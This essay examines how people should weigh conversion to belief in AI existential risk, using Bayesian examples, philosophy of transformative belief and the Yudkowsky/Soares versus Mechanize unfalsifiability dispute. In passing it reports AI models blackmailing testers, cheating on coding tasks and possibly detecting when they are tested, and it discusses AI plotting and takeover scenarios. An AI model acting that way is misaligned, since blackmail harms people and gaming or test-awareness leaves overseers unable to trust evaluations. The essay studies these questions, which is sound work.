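Suppose Daniel and Maya are engineers who used to laugh together about killer robots, and Maya now says that AI has a 40 percent chance of ending humanity. Her figure doesn't show that she has lost her judgement, as a belief that 2 + 2 = 5 might, because it isn't far enough above the one in three given by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Nor should she conclude that Daniel is in denial just because he isn't frightened. He might point out that she has made friends in an AI safety reading group,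 and she might reply that he owns shares in a company that sells AI. Each would have identified an influence on the other that has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, but neither would have found a mistake.

Daniel can estimate how much weight to give Maya's change of mind before he hears her reasons. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he has overlooked a good argument. If he has, someone like Maya has a 30 percent chance of becoming convinced. If he hasn't, she still has a 10 percent chance, because friends or worry could convince her. Since Maya is convinced, he should put the chance that he has overlooked a good argument at (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 43 percent. This gives him a very good reason to ask what she has been reading, but no reason to adopt her estimate. Maya can send him what she read, whereas Catherine may have only a private experience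 to report.

De Cruz offers Augustine as a model for converts. Before he became a Christian, Augustine followed Manichaeism, a religion founded by the Persian prophet Mani, and persuaded his friend Honoratus to join too. He later wrote to Honoratus to recommend Christianity. Honoratus could reasonably have replied that Augustine had already misled him once. So Augustine went through the Manichaeans' objections to the Bible, such as discrepancies between the Old and New Testaments, and explained why he now found them weak, rather than asking Honoratus to rely on his conversion.

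Yudkowsky is in a similar position, since he wanted to hasten superintelligence before he wanted to stop it. A sceptic would learn more by asking which of his old reasons he now rejects, and whether he is right to reject them, than by taking his earlier error as a sign that he could be wrong again or that he is unusually well placed to see the mistake. Similarly, people who have left the AI risk worldview are not more credible just because they once held it.

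### Disagreeing with last year's self

Last year Elena put the chance that AI will end humanity at 2 percent, and now she puts it at 40 percent. She remembers being a sensible person last year.

Blanchard and Paul argue that a transformative convert should treat her former self as a peer who disagrees with her. The conversion changed how she assesses evidence, so she can't judge independently whether it was an improvement. Her new view would look better to her either way. They conclude that what she should do next depends on how people should respond to disagreement with peers in general. If people should average their credence with a peer's, Elena's should be (2 + 40) / 2 = 21 percent. If they may keep their own, she can stay at 40 percent.

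There is more than one way to split the difference. A credence of 2 percent means odds of 1 to 49, and 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3. If Elena multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, she gets odds of about 0.117 to 1, or 10 percent, which is about half the simple average. These odds are higher than her old odds by the same factor as they are lower than her new ones. De Cruz doesn't have to choose between the two methods, because her version of conciliationism doesn't require people to split the difference exactly.

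The problem of self-disagreement arises only for a convert who has gained no new evidence or arguments, because Blanchard and Paul don't count a less informed earlier self as a peer. If Elena read nothing about AI until this year, she has no more reason to average her old view with her new one than to average last week's weather forecast with this morning's.

Elena can check whether what she learned was enough to justify the change. To go from odds of 1 to 49 (2 percent) to odds of 2 to 3 (40 percent), she needs evidence that is about 33 times as likely if AI will end humanity as if it won't. Suppose she decides that the year's test results and her own experience with new models are together worth a factor of 5. Last year's Elena, given the same evidence, would have reached odds of 5 to 49, or 9 percent. Something else took her from 9 to 40 percent. Perhaps she reinterpreted old facts, or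 spent more time with people who were worried. Blanchard and Paul's problem does apply to that part of the change. The peer she disagrees with is the Elena who would have stopped at 9 percent, and splitting the difference with her gives about 25 percent.

Finding a mistake in her old reasoning would also count as learning. Perhaps she used to say 2 percent because she pictured robots with guns and assumed an army could defeat them. If she has since noticed that an AI could do harm through computers, or by paying people, she needn't treat her former self as a peer on that point.

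Probably few people come to fear AI without gaining new evidence or arguments. Borretti gathered evidence over years, and AI changes so fast that almost anyone following it has new evidence since last year. Even Beth, who talked herself out of the belief by rewording the arguments for it, had gained the argument that the old wording had misled her. The clearest case of a change without new evidence or arguments would be someone who knew the literature thoroughly, learned nothing for months, then felt the danger one night and woke up with a credence ten times higher. Mixed cases like Elena's are probably much more common.

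Learning more doesn't always make someone a better judge, though. Jurors who have heard only the prosecution know more than they did before the trial, but they would be wrong to make up their minds. A convert who has read only what worried friends recommended is in the same position. She needs to read the arguments against AI existential risk, and averaging her view with her earlier, uninformed one is a poor substitute.

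De Cruz thinks that converts gain useful first-hand experience of their religious beliefs changing, which should make them more open to people who disagree. Blanchard and Paul reply that people can know beforehand that their beliefs might change, and that this possibility is what worries someone who is afraid of converting.

They also discuss Daniel Garber's advice to someone who has accepted Pascal's wager and practised religion until faith came. The practice may produce faith whether or not God exists, and the believer can't tell afterwards which is the case. Garber thinks the believer should go on believing, keep reviewing the evidence, and be very cautious about acting on the new belief when the stakes are high. For Elena, this might mean not selling her house in the first month. But the advice is harder to apply to AI, because doing nothing is also a high-stakes choice if the danger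 is real. She could start with steps that make sense whether she puts the risk at 2 percent or 40 percent, such as supporting independent tests of new models.

### Ulysses without the shipwreck

Someone who fears being converted could stay away from believers. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul (2021) argues that this can be reasonable, though she wishes it weren't.

Paul first explains why we should imagine other people's lives from the inside. To judge fairly what people tell us about their lives, we need to know what those lives are like for them, and imagining them is the natural way to find out. She compares this with watching film from a camera on a skier's helmet. An Israeli who imagines a Palestinian's life in the West Bank in this way may come to understand the Palestinian's beliefs, and may change her own. But doing so might also permanently change how she reasons, and she can't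 know beforehand whether she would approve of the change.

In Homer's story, the Sirens' song would drive Ulysses to wreck his ship, so he has himself bound to the mast while he listens. In Paul's version there is no wreck, and people disagree about what the song does. Those who have heard it say it put them in touch with a deep truth, while those who haven't think it damaged the listeners' minds so badly that the listeners can't see the damage. Ulysses would normally decide whether to listen by imagining how he would respond, but imagining the song accurately would be enough like hearing it to carry the same risk.

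Paul thinks a religious sceptic can be in this position. Taking up the believer's point of view might turn him into someone he would now consider irrational, who would then find what looked like evidence for God. A believer can fear the sceptic's point of view for the same reason. Paul finds the idea that closed-mindedness could be rational repugnant, but says she has no good argument against it.

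The paradox applies less well to AI than to religion. Believers may say that only people who are open to God can detect the evidence for God, but people who fear AI usually tell sceptics to read test results and don't ask them to feel dread first. So the paradox doesn't excuse Hannah's refusal to open the book her club had chosen. Even Blanchard and Paul's religious sceptic is willing to read some natural theology.

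The arguments about AI don't seem to have the power of the Sirens' song either. Sigal Samuel was drawn to each side but soon lost her conviction when she read the other, and the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment barely changed their minds. Exceptional forecasters may be harder to sway than other people, though, and an eight-week project is very different from living among believers.

Suppose a sceptic is offered a room in a house where everyone works on AI safety. Living there might help her understand her housemates much better. After a year, though, she might find the view that AI is a normal technology absurd, and be unable to tell whether she had learned something or just got used to the people around her. The case of Nathan, the student who became depressed when the danger began to feel real, is another reason for her to be careful. He thought his judgement got worse too. But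 since the feeling of dread isn't evidence about AI, she can turn down the room and still read everything the people there write.

### Is a false conclusion a reason not to listen?

Paul's sceptic worries about what sort of person he would become. Schwenkler raises a related puzzle about truth alone. From the point of view of someone who believes that AI won't end humanity, anything that convinces them otherwise will leave them with a false belief. They know that they would later see the change as an improvement, but they would see it that way whether or not the new belief was true. The puzzle is whether this gives them a reason to avoid the arguments.

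The puzzle doesn't assume that people can choose what to believe. They can choose what to read and whom to spend time with, and it is sometimes sensible to worry about how those choices will affect their beliefs. Schwenkler mentions a secret agent who has to infiltrate an extremist group and might become less opposed to its ideas. Similarly, an AI safety researcher might turn down a job at an AI company because she fears that the salary and the colleagues would make her too optimistic.

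Schwenkler rejects four responses, including these two. People who "stand pat" always count losing a core belief as a harm. An engineer who did this would have a reason to avoid any evidence against his view, and a stronger reason the more central the view was to his life. People who "risk it" always engage with opposing views, trusting that they will end up believing what is true. Schwenkler thinks this overrates people's ability to tell true claims from false ones that seem reasonable.

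The advice to "proceed with caution" is hard to follow because people can't stay on guard all the time. If they guard themselves by testing every claim against what they already believe, they can't take in anything new. For example, someone who dismisses every alarming test result because they believe AI is an ordinary product, and ordinary products don't scheme, has looked at the evidence without considering that it might show they are wrong.

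The remaining response is "it depends". It might depend on how well justified the current belief is, but conspiracy theorists can often offer plenty of justification, while most people would struggle to justify their belief in human dignity and are still right to protect it. Or it might depend on whether the new belief would come from learning or from manipulation, but people on opposite sides disagree about which is which. An atheist may see a religious revival as emotional manipulation, while someone who converted there thinks it revealed the truth.

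Schwenkler's own answer relies on the difference between knowing something and merely believing it. Suppose a man goes home to turn off a stove that he wrongly believes is on. His belief explains why he goes, but he can't be going because the stove is on, since it is off. He could go for that reason only if he knew that the stove was on. In the same way, the fact that a view is false can be someone's reason for avoiding being talked into it only if they know that it is false. Merely believing that it is false isn't enough, however confident they are.

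People can also use what they know about which methods are reliable. We know that weighing public evidence is a good way to find out how old the Earth is and that reading ancient myths literally isn't, so it is rational to choose the geology course. Schwenkler thinks we should welcome experiences that might change our beliefs to the extent that those experiences are ways of learning how things are.

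One objection is that people who merely believe something usually think they know it, so the answer doesn't tell them what to do. Schwenkler accepts this. He says he is explaining how it can be rational to refuse in some cases and to listen in others, without offering a way to tell which case one is in. He is disappointed that, on his account, someone with a radically false worldview may have no rational way to choose what would correct it. They might need some other reason to take the risk, such as an invitation from a loved one. In a milder example, Julia Wise looked at AI risk again because a friend was worried.

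If Schwenkler is right, few people can justify refusing to hear the other side about AI on the ground that it is false. Someone who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 40 percent doesn't know that it will, and someone who puts it at 2 percent would hardly claim to know that it won't. Yudkowsky and Soares may think they know what superintelligence would do, but if they are wrong, their confidence doesn't give them the right to stop listening.

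People are more likely to know something useful about how others would try to persuade them. A reading group that studies the critics alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a way of learning. A person could reasonably decline a retreat that leaves people short of sleep and makes doubters unwelcome, even if everything the speakers said was true.

### Who could settle the question?

Paul's paradox arises only when there is no arbiter that both sides accept. The debate over AI risk has something like a partial arbiter, because people on both sides can use the same models, read the same test reports and check whether a forecast about next year's models came true. A sceptic can see that a model has passed a mathematics test or deceived a tester without becoming a believer.

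Most people can't check much of the evidence about AI risk themselves. Augustine thought that all knowledge has to begin with trust, and gave the example of children accepting other people's word about who their parents are. He criticised the Manichaeans for promising reasons for everything. A chemistry teacher also has to trust somebody about neural networks, and people who disagree about whom to trust may not get much help from public evidence.

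The most important claim, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," is also the hardest to check, because someone would have to build a superintelligence to test it. The claim would be refuted if people survived and confirmed if everyone died.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't offer enough evidence that we could check now. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence. But they say that a theory of how training shapes AI should make testable predictions about today's systems, and that a theory without them is "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that the book instead relies on parables, including a long story about a fictional AI called Sable.

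According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies would struggle to steer a superintelligence's goals. As an example of why, they point out that humans crave ice cream and Doritos, which would have been hard to predict from how evolution works. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, whereas training adjusts all the connections in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. They also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as models resorting to blackmail in tests or cheating on coding tasks, shows human vices and doesn't suggest an alien mind.

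Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI. Companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so Yudkowsky and Soares think friendliness is weak evidence of what a chatbot wants. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away anybody's behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings in home-made cookies could be planning to poison the office, but we don't believe that without specific evidence. They conclude that the methods of Yudkowsky and Soares's book are closer to theology than to science, because it uses long chains of abstract reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist yet, and ends in a choice between solving alignment and extinction.

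Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and could lose a lot if governments stopped AI development. They begin the essay, which is on the company's website, by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares have interests too, since they have a book to sell and an institute that exists because of the danger.

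S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers them point by point. Some models have shown an odd fixation on spirals, which S.K. thinks is an alien drive that people struggle to explain. S.K. adds that even if AIs did have human drives, preventing them from doing terrible things might be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. also argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so we learn little from not catching one plotting to kill everyone. Someone who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more generally that it is silly to dismiss a danger because weaker systems haven't shown it, if there are good reasons to expect it only in very capable ones.

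Whether good behaviour counts against the theory depends on what the theory predicts about weaker systems. Suppose that if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody catches an AI in a serious plot before it is strong enough to succeed, and that if they are wrong there is no chance. Elena starts out 40 percent confident that they are right. Each year in which nobody catches a plot multiplies her odds by 0.9, so she should be at 37.5 percent after one year and 28 percent after five. The theory would then be testable, though slowly. But if weak AIs would never plot even if the theory is true, years without a plot are not evidence either way, so Elena should stay at 40 percent and Daniel can't use the good behaviour of today's chatbots to support his view.

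The charge of unfalsifiability can apply to both sides. People who see AI as a normal technology could treat every failure as a fault that a company will fix, unless they say in advance which failures would change their minds. The two sides also interpret the same history differently. Barnett and colleagues think language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found and patched problems. Borretti looked at some of the same years and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

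They also disagree about whether people will have time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment methods have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would get a second try. Barnett and colleagues expect AI's power to grow gradually, with some AIs being like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think engineers will find and fix problems in those AIs.

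This part of the dispute is easier to test before a catastrophe. If engineers keep finding problems in stronger models, and their repairs keep working in the next generation, that supports Barnett and colleagues. If the repairs work in tests but fail in ordinary use, that supports Yudkowsky and Soares. S.K. adds that the most advanced models can probably tell when someone is testing them, which would make good test results less reassuring.

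People who disagree can also bet. In the same forum discussion, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI advancing as fast as some people expect. A bet on extinction is harder because nobody could collect the winnings, but the worried person can take the money first and repay a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. Suppose Elena's 40 percent and a sceptic's 2 percent both refer to the next ten years. Ignoring interest, Elena should be willing to take $100 now and repay up to about $167 in ten years, since she sees only a 60 percent chance of having to repay it. The sceptic should accept anything above about $102, so they could agree on $130 without first agreeing about AI.
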